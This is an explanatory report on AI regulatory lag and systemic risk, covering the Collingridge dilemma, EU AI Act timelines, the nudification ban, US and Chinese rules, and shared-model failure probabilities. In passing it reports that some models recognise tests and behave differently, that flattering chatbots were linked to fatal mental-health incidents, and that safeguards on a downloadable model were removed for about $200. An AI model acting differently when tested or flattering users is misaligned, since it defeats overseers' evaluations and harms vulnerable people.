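# Whether AI Outpacing Regulation Creates Systemic Risk, and How Governments Can Track Immediate and Long-Term Risks Together

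## What regulatory lag and systemic risk mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems change within months, while laws take years to write and apply. Regulatory lag is the delay between a change in AI, or in how people use it, and a public response that changes what someone must do or gives material help, such as a legal duty in force or money that reaches victims. A speech or a draft bill does not end the lag. Systemic risk, in its broad sense, is the risk that damage spreads beyond the people it first reaches and through a sector, an economy or a society.

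The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, illustrates the delay. The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and on which many other products are built. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) recounts that EU lawmakers were still fighting over the most capable of these models in the last weeks of negotiation. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The makers of such models therefore had no duties under the Act until four years after the proposal.

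A legislature that starts now faces a harder version of the same problem. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held for another four years, the tasks would be roughly 100 to 4,000 times as long. The pace may not hold, but such a wide range is itself a problem, because nobody drafting a law can know what kind of system it will apply to.

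### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the general claim that technology changes faster than law and institutions adapt. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) attributes the problem both to new technologies developing ever faster and to the institutions that might oversee them, which are, if anything, slowing down as legislatures deadlock, rule-making becomes rigid and court cases drag on. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under no meaningful rules at all. American food law is an old example of outdated rules. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. They soon learned that a large share of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did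 not revise the law until 1996. The AI Act came close to leaving a technology without meaningful rules, since its 2021 text had none written for models like those behind ChatGPT.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law, which is not in itself a harm. Law can lag behind a technology for decades without serious consequences if the technology does little damage or older law already covers it. For example, fraud law still applies when a chatbot writes the fraudulent letter. As the Verfassungsblog piece notes, governments could also narrow the gap by slowing the technology's development or release, though that option meets political and industry opposition.

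Faster legislation would not solve a harder problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) quotes his description of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why. A new technology's effects become apparent only after people have built it into products, deployed it widely and rearranged their lives around it. This process also gives companies, workers and customers an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

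Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to keep decisions correctable. He advised keeping several technical options alive, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but neglect much of this advice. AI fits poorly with his preference for many small units. The UN panel reports that the three largest suppliers hold over 60% of the global market for paid access to foundation models, the large models under many AI products.

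The dilemma is more severe in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge of a risk and the capacity to control it as separate conditions, and finds that industrial democracies have often had enough of one to make up for a shortage of the other. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before emission controls arrived, but the controls caught up because scientists already understood the chemistry of the pollutants. Knowledge of the risks was poorer for nuclear power and civil aviation, since the worst accidents are rare and have complex causes. But these risks were easier to control, because competent operators ran a limited number of facilities or highly standardised machines, with several layers of backup.

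The article warns that catching up late counts as success only when the damage is reversible and doesn't arrive as a sudden collapse. It also says societies are worst at managing risks that have newly identified causes, depend on how people and politics respond to an invention, or come from capabilities that are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". General-purpose AI fits all three descriptions fairly well. It has few leading developers, just as there are few reactor operators, but more than a billion people use AI products every week, and developers can do almost nothing about misuse of a model once they let anyone download it.

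### The evidence dilemma

Two international assessments from 2026 restate the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The UN's panel, which has 40 members from every region (UN announcement, 1 July 2026), emphasizes the risk of acting too late. It says policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but the time to make those decisions may have passed before the evidence exists. The panel leaves the risks of acting too early mostly implicit, so anyone who reads only its version will find waiting harder to defend.

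The dilemma is close to Collingridge's, in which the effects of a technology such as the motor car become clear if people wait long enough. But AI changes while researchers study it, so good evidence often describes a model that people have stopped using. According to the UN panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A careful two-year study of how the 2025 models affected mathematics teaching would describe tools unlike those in the classroom by the time it was finished.

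Waiting may also yield less knowledge than it should, because the tools for evaluating AI are becoming less reliable. The panel gives several reasons. Developers hold most of the information about their own systems and largely design the safety tests. Models sometimes memorise published answers, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, which then cannot be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", because testers can build changing, realistic environments, researchers can look inside models for hidden behaviour, and authorities can monitor systems after release. Each of these provides usable evidence sooner, which is the only way to ease the dilemma without slowing AI itself.

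Bengio and colleagues say the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest. Scams and non-consensual sexual imagery made with AI are well documented, even if nobody has good figures on how common they are. A government that cites the dilemma as a reason to delay acting on them is misusing the idea.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" was used in finance before it was applied to AI. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments asked how to recognise institutions whose failure would endanger everyone else. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an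 impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the real economy.

An institution's systemic importance depends on its size, whether others could take over its services, and how far its distress would spread through its links with others. Small institutions can be systemically important as a group if they fall into distress at the same time. Even a large loss, such as a collapse in share prices that makes households poorer, is systemic only if some financial service stops working or becomes sharply more expensive. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, a textbook chapter, compares one failure causing the next to falling dominoes, and a single shock hitting many institutions together to a tsunami.

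The AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. Under the definition adopted in 2024, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model to the products built on it. Read literally, the capability threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so an older model could fall below it without becoming any less dangerous. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which carries one of the Act's explanatory notes, a model can also qualify as presenting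 systemic risk because of its reach in the market.

The financial and AI Act definitions of systemic risk differ widely. Suppose most of a country's banks buy the same credit-scoring program from one supplier. A faulty update makes it reject nearly every small business, the banks stop lending in the same week, and sound firms run out of cash. This would clearly be systemic in the financial sense. The AI Act's definition does not cover it, because the program only scores credit and a competent team could have written it ten years ago, so it is neither a general-purpose model nor near the frontier. Conversely, a leading model that helped a novice make a pathogen would fall within the Act's definition even if no bank or other connected institution failed, since Recital 110 lists lower barriers to biological weapons among its examples.

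A government that used either definition alone to decide which risks to track would miss one of these two events. The broad sense of systemic risk covers both. Bengio and colleagues use the term in yet another way, for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI, such as lost jobs or weakened human judgement. Officials from different bodies can therefore agree that a risk is systemic but mean different things by the term.

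In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed what academics have treated as systemic risks. They adopted the AI Act's definition and searched three databases for phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "structural harm" and "societal impact". They screened 1,781 documents and analysed 86, from which they identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of those risks. The categories are control (AI acting against human interests), democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

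Uuk and colleagues included each category because scholars have written about it, and they did not judge how plausible any of these risks is. They worked from a rapid first reading of English-language documents. They also note that the risks in this literature usually build up over time and rarely have a single source, unlike a bank failing over a weekend.

Regulatory lag appears in the taxonomy as both a cause and a harm. The sources of risk include limits in governance frameworks, while governance as a category of risk covers the failures of regulation and oversight that follow when AI is too complex and changes too fast to govern well. If failed oversight is itself a systemic risk, then slow oversight creates systemic risk by definition. A more useful test is whether lag leads to damage in any of the other twelve categories.

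### Immediate and long-term risk

An immediate risk is a harm that AI systems now in use already cause or could cause at any time. A long-term risk depends on more capable AI, wider use or slow accumulation. Both 2026 assessments make a similar distinction. Bengio and colleagues separate risks with documented harms from others that are more uncertain but could be severe. The UN panel lists present harms, then considers catastrophes that could follow from the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can manage. When a harm could happen, how certain it is and how severe it would be are separate questions. Neither assessment proposes treating present harms as proven and modest and future harms as speculative and enormous, and doing so would be wrong.

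A risk classified as long-term by calendar time can arrive within a year. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known flaws in real software, the top score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about twelve months, according to the UN panel. By then, preview models were finding unknown flaws in major operating systems, including one flaw that was 27 years old. An official who classified expert-level AI hacking as a future risk in early 2025 would have needed to reclassify it by the spring of 2026.

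A risk's certainty does not depend on whether it is immediate or long-term either. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. People already use those models, so the risk is immediate, though its size is disputed and the worst outcome would be a disaster. The electricity and water that AI data centres consume pose a long-term risk, because the effects build up slowly. This risk has a fairly solid basis because demand is plainly growing, even though the UN panel finds no standard way of measuring it.

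Present harms can also be as severe as any other for the person harmed. The UN panel links chatbots that flatter and agree with their users to several grave mental health incidents, some fatal. A slow harm may be slight at every step. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, but the combined effect of millions of small losses is unknown. The panel says existing studies capture snapshots and "not the cumulative trajectory".

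The AI Act's general definition of risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity but does not include when the harm might occur. That timing determines which tools are useful to a government worried about regulatory lag. A government has time to write a law that takes four years if a severe but uncertain harm is ten years away, but it must rely on existing powers if the harm could happen tomorrow.

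## How to measure the lag between AI and its regulation

Two people can disagree by years about how late a law is because they measure the lag between different events. The lag can start when a technology appears, when many people begin to use it, or when someone documents a harm. It can end when a legislature passes a law, when the duties in it apply, or when an authority can punish a breach. A figure for regulatory lag means little unless its author names both events and says how much of the technology's use the figure covers.

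### Observational, institutional and distributive lag

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay in governing embodied AI into three parts. Embodied AI acts through a physical machine, such as an industrial robot. Observational lag is the time before public bodies can reliably see a change in the use of AI and its effects on people's tasks. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

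Suppose a warehouse buys robots to carry goods between shelves, while its workers go on picking, packing and checking. Employment statistics show that the workers still have jobs, but they don't show that part of each job has gone. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure doesn't show which tasks moved to machines. The observational clock can therefore run for years even though every official number is accurate. The institutional clock starts once statisticians confirm that hours are falling, and it might stop when a ministry funds retraining. The distributive clock runs until a worker gets a training place or a payment.

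Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Including formal reviews is generous, because opening one requires hardly anyone to act differently and some reviews change nothing. A stricter measure would count the lag as continuing until there is a new duty or material help. Governments would benefit from recording both the date a review opens and the date the stricter measure is met, because the time between them shows how long their investigations take to change anything.

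Liu also wants coverage reported alongside delay, because a government may respond quickly to the deployments it sees but never see most of them. For example, an inspectorate might act on every AI system reported to it, taking 30 days on average, in a sector where firms report only one system in ten. That average covers only a tenth of the sector's systems. The other nine tenths have had no response yet, so nobody can calculate even the median delay for the whole sector. Reporting "30 days" without stating the 10% coverage would therefore be misleading.

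The article proposes these measurements but doesn't carry them out for any sector, and Liu says there is little direct data on robots running general AI models. He supports his claim that lag is the biggest risk of embodied AI with an argument instead. He reasons that lag comes before job loss, concentrated market power and accidents because it determines whether anyone catches them before they become entrenched. He calls lag a "risk multiplier", which is fair, but if a harm is small, a moderate delay in regulating it still leaves a fairly small harm.

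Most of the scheme also works for AI without a body, such as chatbots or credit-scoring programs. The three clocks, the test of a substantive response and the pairing of delay with coverage apply just as well. So does the point about tasks, since an accountant keeps the same job title even when software drafts all the letters.

Measuring the lag for chatbots requires more frequent data than for robots. Robots need capital, safety certification and installation at a site, all of which slow them down and leave records, so yearly statistics might be enough. Those would be far too slow for chatbots, because a developer can change one for hundreds of millions of users in an afternoon. Distributive lag also needs a wider definition than Liu's, which is based on wages, hours and regions. For someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, material help means getting the image taken down.

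### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's dates are well documented. The table combines those in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, with those in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It shows the number of completed months since the Commission's proposal.

| Event | Date | Months since proposal |
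|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| First prohibitions apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can fine makers of those models | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| High-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

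The Act's heaviest duties short of a ban, such as risk management and checks before sale, fall on high-risk systems. Stand-alone high-risk systems, listed in Annex III, include AI used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply in August 2026, and those for products a year later. The Omnibus postponed the first deadline by 16 months and the second by 12, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

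The table covers only the EU's own procedure, which is part of the lag. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, duties for general-purpose models took 32 months to apply, and the power to fine took 44. Employers were already using software to screen job applicants well before 2021, so the lag for that software is longer than 79 months. The EU therefore regulated general-purpose models, which it had not foreseen, faster than the screening software it had set out to regulate.

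Coverage will also be incomplete when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The European Union's regulation exempts any type and model of system that a provider lawfully put on the market before then, unless its design later changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can still sell the same program to private employers in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. A government that recorded December 2027 as the end of the lag would be counting exempt systems as covered.

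### The years that standards take

The European Union says the postponement was needed because national authorities and technical standards were not ready on time. The Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying what an engineer should measure or what score is good enough. Harmonised standards supply that detail, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement.

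According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and wanted them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on how providers manage quality, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, while the others were still in development. By then the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points the makers of those models to a code of practice, which helps them comply but doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does.

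Starting early was evidently not enough, so anyone estimating the lag of a future AI law should add several years for standards if its duties are unworkable without them. The Commission had wanted to link the new dates to when the supporting material was ready. The final text has fixed delays instead, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent a slow committee from delaying the law indefinitely. But the EU could face the same problem in 2027 if the standards are still missing, and the regulation urges the Commission to have the material ready "to avoid further delays".

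Delay alone doesn't improve a law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time. Someone who thinks the high-risk duties are badly needed could make a similar complaint, since a 16-month delay doesn't protect anyone or fix the text.

### Converting months into doublings

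A delay of 16 months would be unremarkable in most fields of law. Dividing the delay by the time a measure of AI capability takes to double expresses it in terms of AI progress. One such measure is the task time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the time horizon of leading models is doubling about every 3.6 months.

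At 3.6 months per doubling, the 16-month postponement covers about 4.44 doublings, and 2 to the power of 4.44 is roughly 22. If the trend holds, the leading models at the end of the postponement will complete tasks about 22 times as long as the leading models could at its start. The 12-month postponement for AI in regulated products covers 3.3 doublings, or a ten-fold rise. These results depend heavily on the doubling time. At seven months per doubling, the slow end of the range that the UN's scientific panel cites, task length rises only five-fold in 16 months.

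None of these figures measures risk or harm. METR's tasks are mostly software work, while the postponed duties cover uses such as hiring, exam marking and medical devices. A program can unlawfully mark down women's job applications without being able to write software. How much harm it does depends on how many people it scores, how often it errs and whether anyone can overturn the result. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes, or make mistakes that are harder to spot. EU law on discrimination and data protection also applies to employers throughout the 16 months, so applicants still have some protection.

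The calculation contains no information about the postponed rule, so it would give 22 even if the rule were useless. It can show how far the technology may move from what legislators and standards committees had in mind. That is a good reason to reread a draft before it takes effect, particularly where it prescribes tests, but it doesn't justify calling a delay 22 times as dangerous.

### A ban within a year

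The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also contains one of the EU's fastest AI rules, a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into nude or sexual images. In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Within days, users were using it to make realistic sexual images of women and girls without their consent. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports an estimate by AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, that the tool produced at least 6,700 of these images on 5 and 6 January.

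The Commission's original Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. National governments added it to their position on 10 March 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* dates the provisional deal to 7 May. The governments had given final approval by 29 June, when EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported it. The law entered into force on 27 July, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December, a little over eleven months after the new feature appeared.

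Liu's three clocks give quite different results here. Observational lag was days long, at least for Grok, whose images circulated in public. Smaller apps that deliver their images privately would be much harder to count. Institutional lag was short by Liu's test, because the Commission had opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, before governments agreed on a ban. If only the new ban counts, the lag was about eleven months. Distributive lag has not clearly ended, since the ban gives victims no money or other direct help and leaves their remedies to national law.

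The ban seems to have passed quickly mainly because of the bill that carried it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators split the AI amendments from a wider digital package and fast-tracked them, because the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August. The AI amendments, whose deadline frightened companies and governments, became law in eight months. The rest of the package, which the Commission published on the same day, was still under negotiation in July, which makes this close to a natural comparison.

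The deadline gave leverage to anyone prepared to hold up the bill. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* that France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill unless it included the ban on sexual deepfakes. A day later, the Commission removed the main argument for doing nothing by confirming, according to The Next Web, that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such images.

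The ban was also cheap to comply with, and few people were willing to oppose it. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the bill, says in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) that most providers already had safeguards and would pay very little to comply. The ban also didn't have to wait for a harmonised standard. The law bans systems intended for making these images and systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce them without reasonable safeguards. It judges those safeguards against current practice and lists examples, such as filtering users' requests and the system's outputs.

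Most AI risks lack these advantages. A hiring program that rejects older applicants produces no shocking picture, and fixing it costs employers and suppliers money. The eleven-month figure also depends on counting from Grok. An app called DeepNude was turning photographs of women into fake nudes in 2019, and the ban came more than seven years after that. The response to the scandal was quick, but it followed a long period in which the harm was known and the EU had no specific rule against the tools.

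### What binds frontier developers in December 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, face very different obligations depending on where they operate. The EU has the broadest binding law, the AI Act. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model presents systemic risk as the Act defines it, its maker must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

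California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has bound the largest developers since January 2026. As enacted, it requires them to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and to protect employees who raise concerns. It largely lets the companies choose their own risk limits. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. As of early December 2026 it is not yet in force, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

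China regulates AI through a series of narrower measures. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for unlawful content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures don't cover models that a company develops and uses only internally, where some of the more serious dangers could first appear. Separate rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. In 2026, China also issued a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Liu notes that it sets priorities for standards but doesn't require regular reports on where robots are used or how they affect jobs.

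The main US federal arrangement for frontier developers is the voluntary White House Accord, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president that day praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the accord set no dates, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed dates with officials on 3 December.

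By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

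Under Liu's test, the accord doesn't end the lag because it changes no enforceable obligation. But if the companies meet its deadlines, they will have auditors about three months after signing, whereas the EU took more than four years to impose its first duties on model makers. That speed has some value to a government with no statute to rely on, provided officials check whether the auditors get real access and report what they find. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

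American rules can also disappear. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed federal agencies to take many actions, but AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a proposed national framework that would override state AI laws. The version it describes, from July, had not been enacted. If Congress adopted such a framework without duties equivalent to California's, a lag that California had ended would begin again.

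### No rule, a late rule, an unenforced rule and an obsolete rule

The complaint that regulation is behind AI can refer to any of four conditions, each with a different remedy. The first is that no rule exists, so nobody has a legal duty that addresses the problem. Before the Omnibus, the EU had no ban on AI systems capable of making sexual deepfakes, but the Commission could investigate X under platform law, and national criminal law could apply to some users. Anyone who claims that no rule exists therefore has to specify who lacks a duty, in this case the company supplying the tool. Only a legislature, or an authority with power to issue rules, can fill this gap.

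A late rule has been enacted but doesn't apply yet, like the high-risk duties in the AI Act or New York's law. Passing another statute on the same subject would achieve little. It is more useful to finish the standards, apply older laws in the meantime and find out how many systems the rule won't cover because they reached the market before it applied.

A rule is unenforced when it applies but no authority can or does act on it. Even before its adoption, the nudification ban was at risk of going unenforced. Soares found that in June 2026 only eight of the 27 EU member states had designated an authority to police the AI Act, and even those authorities had limited powers until national parliaments passed the necessary laws. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, said her office was skilled but not yet legally "competent to enforce the AI Act". She named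 Italy and Denmark as two of the few countries ready to enforce the ban. The maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, has no deterrent effect in countries where no authority can impose it.

Enforcement is uneven because the Omnibus gives the Commission the powers of a supervising authority over AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. A small nudification app that runs on someone else's model usually falls outside that group, so its victims depend on their national authority. A record of lag should therefore list enforcement country by country, because a single start date for the ban doesn't show this difference.

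A rule is obsolete when it describes a technology that has since changed, even if an authority enforces it energetically. The AI Act would have been obsolete from the start if legislators had passed the 2021 text unchanged. Thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model can become obsolete in the same way. Adding inspectors can't fix an obsolete rule, and may make the problem worse by holding companies to tests that no longer detect anything.

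The remedy is a way to change a rule without repeating the whole legislative procedure. The Verfassungsblog article on the pacing problem describes how EU law already lets legislators delegate to the Commission the power to amend parts of an act. During the 2023 negotiations, the European Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to add, change or remove whole areas of high-risk use, while the Commission's own proposal would have let it amend only the particular uses within each area. Delegation means that elected representatives no longer actively vote on some decisions, and companies may find it harder to predict what the law will require. Parliament and the governments can each still object to a change before it takes effect, and either can revoke the power.

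## How regulatory lag could make AI failures systemic

Many AI failures stay small. A shop's chatbot quotes the wrong price, someone complains and the shop switches it off. The worry about regulatory lag is that delay makes it more likely that a failure will spread through a sector or a society. When Liu calls lag a "risk multiplier", he means that it enlarges risks that have other causes, such as a faulty model or a careless company. That claim needs four premises:

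1. An AI failure can spread beyond the institution where it starts.
2. A workable safeguard could prevent the failure or contain it.
3. While public bodies delay requiring that safeguard, more people come to depend on AI, or connect more systems to it.
4. Nothing else, such as liability, older law or a company's own interest, supplies the safeguard in the meantime.

Late regulation makes a failure more damaging if, and only if, all four premises hold. An earlier statute would not help where no safeguard works, for example, and would help little where fear of lawsuits has already made companies careful.

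Liu supports this with the example of Weimar Germany, where unemployment more than quadrupled between mid-1929 and early 1932, to over 6 million, and slow institutions contributed to the political breakdown that followed. But Germany also had tight budgets, bitter social conflict and a fragile political order, and Liu counts lag as only one factor among several. We can't tell from this case how much lag worsened the crisis, because we can't observe what would have happened with faster institutions. The argument therefore has to rest on particular mechanisms, and there are at least five candidates.

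### Many institutions relying on one model

If 100 institutions each run their own AI model, and each model independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given quarter, then on average one model fails per quarter. The chance that exactly k models fail is C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from 100. Summing this for k from 10 to 100 gives about a 1 in 13 million chance that ten or more models fail in the same quarter.

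If all 100 institutions instead use one model, which also fails in 1% of quarters, the average is still one failure per quarter. But all 100 institutions now fail together in one quarter out of every 100, on average, and none fail in the rest. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which four independent models serve 25 institutions each.

| Arrangement | Expected failures per quarter | Chance that any institution fails | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
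|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models | 1 | 63% | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| Four models, 25 institutions each | 1 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared model | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Moving from one model to four makes a failure of ten or more institutions about four times as frequent, because any of the four can fail. But a failure usually stops at 25 institutions, leaving 75 that can serve the affected customers.

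Sharing one model also makes the danger harder to detect by counting incidents. A supervisor would see about 40 failures in ten years if the models were separate, and could learn from them, but would have a 67% chance of seeing none if there were one shared model. A long record without failures is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The calculation leaves out some advantages of sharing. A large supplier can afford better engineers than 100 small institutions can. If the shared model failed in only 0.1% of quarters, the expected number of failures would drop to a tenth, and sharing would be worse only if 100 simultaneous failures did more than 1,000 times the damage of one. That could happen in lending, because a firm that one bank wrongly rejects can try another, but it may go bankrupt if every bank rejects it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a similar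 danger, in which a weakness common to widely used models leads many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It also says that the wide availability of open-source models may keep the market from concentrating.

The calculation does not include time, so it shows why shared models are dangerous but not that regulatory lag is to blame. In British finance, at least, the law already exists. Each bank must plan for the loss of an important supplier. The Critical Third Parties regime also lets regulators oversee suppliers that are not financial firms, but this power has no effect until it is used. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry in April for failing to commit to bringing major AI and cloud companies into the regime. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial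 Stability Report* (2026) still stressed the importance of putting the regime into operation.

Rules for individual banks can't address a risk that the banks share. A hundred banks could each name the same backup supplier, and every plan would pass inspection even though all the plans would fail together. The lag here is a delay in using an existing law, and it matters more as more banks move to the same few suppliers.

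### Entrenchment before anyone sees the harm

Suppose a hospital buys software that writes up consultations. Within a year it has let its typists go, and its doctors see more patients each day. Then a researcher finds that the software often drops symptoms when a patient has a strong accent. Switching it off would now mean cancelling appointments, so the hospital keeps it and asks the supplier for a fix. A regulator could have required a test on accented speech before purchase, at little cost. This is the Collingridge dilemma in a single hospital, and it becomes systemic if most hospitals have bought the same product.

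*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) lists slow governance among the structural risks of AI, because the technology's path can become locked in before governance can shape it. The framework is conceptual, and Herrera doesn't test it on data. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) goes further and argues that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time. It compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders does far more good before the virus has spread than after.

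The comparison to a virus fits models that anyone can download better than models that a company hosts itself. Nobody can recall a virus, but a company can correct a model it hosts for every customer at once. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment in which researchers spent roughly $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. Once a downloadable model is released, a new rule can bind the developer's next model but can't restore safeguards that have been removed from existing copies.

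The best-known reply is that governments have more time than the speed of AI progress suggests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people confuse what AI can do with how fast organisations adopt it. Adoption is slower because organisations have to retrain staff, redesign work and satisfy safety rules. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because they had to rearrange their buildings and work around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, a law that takes four years would still arrive early in its adoption.

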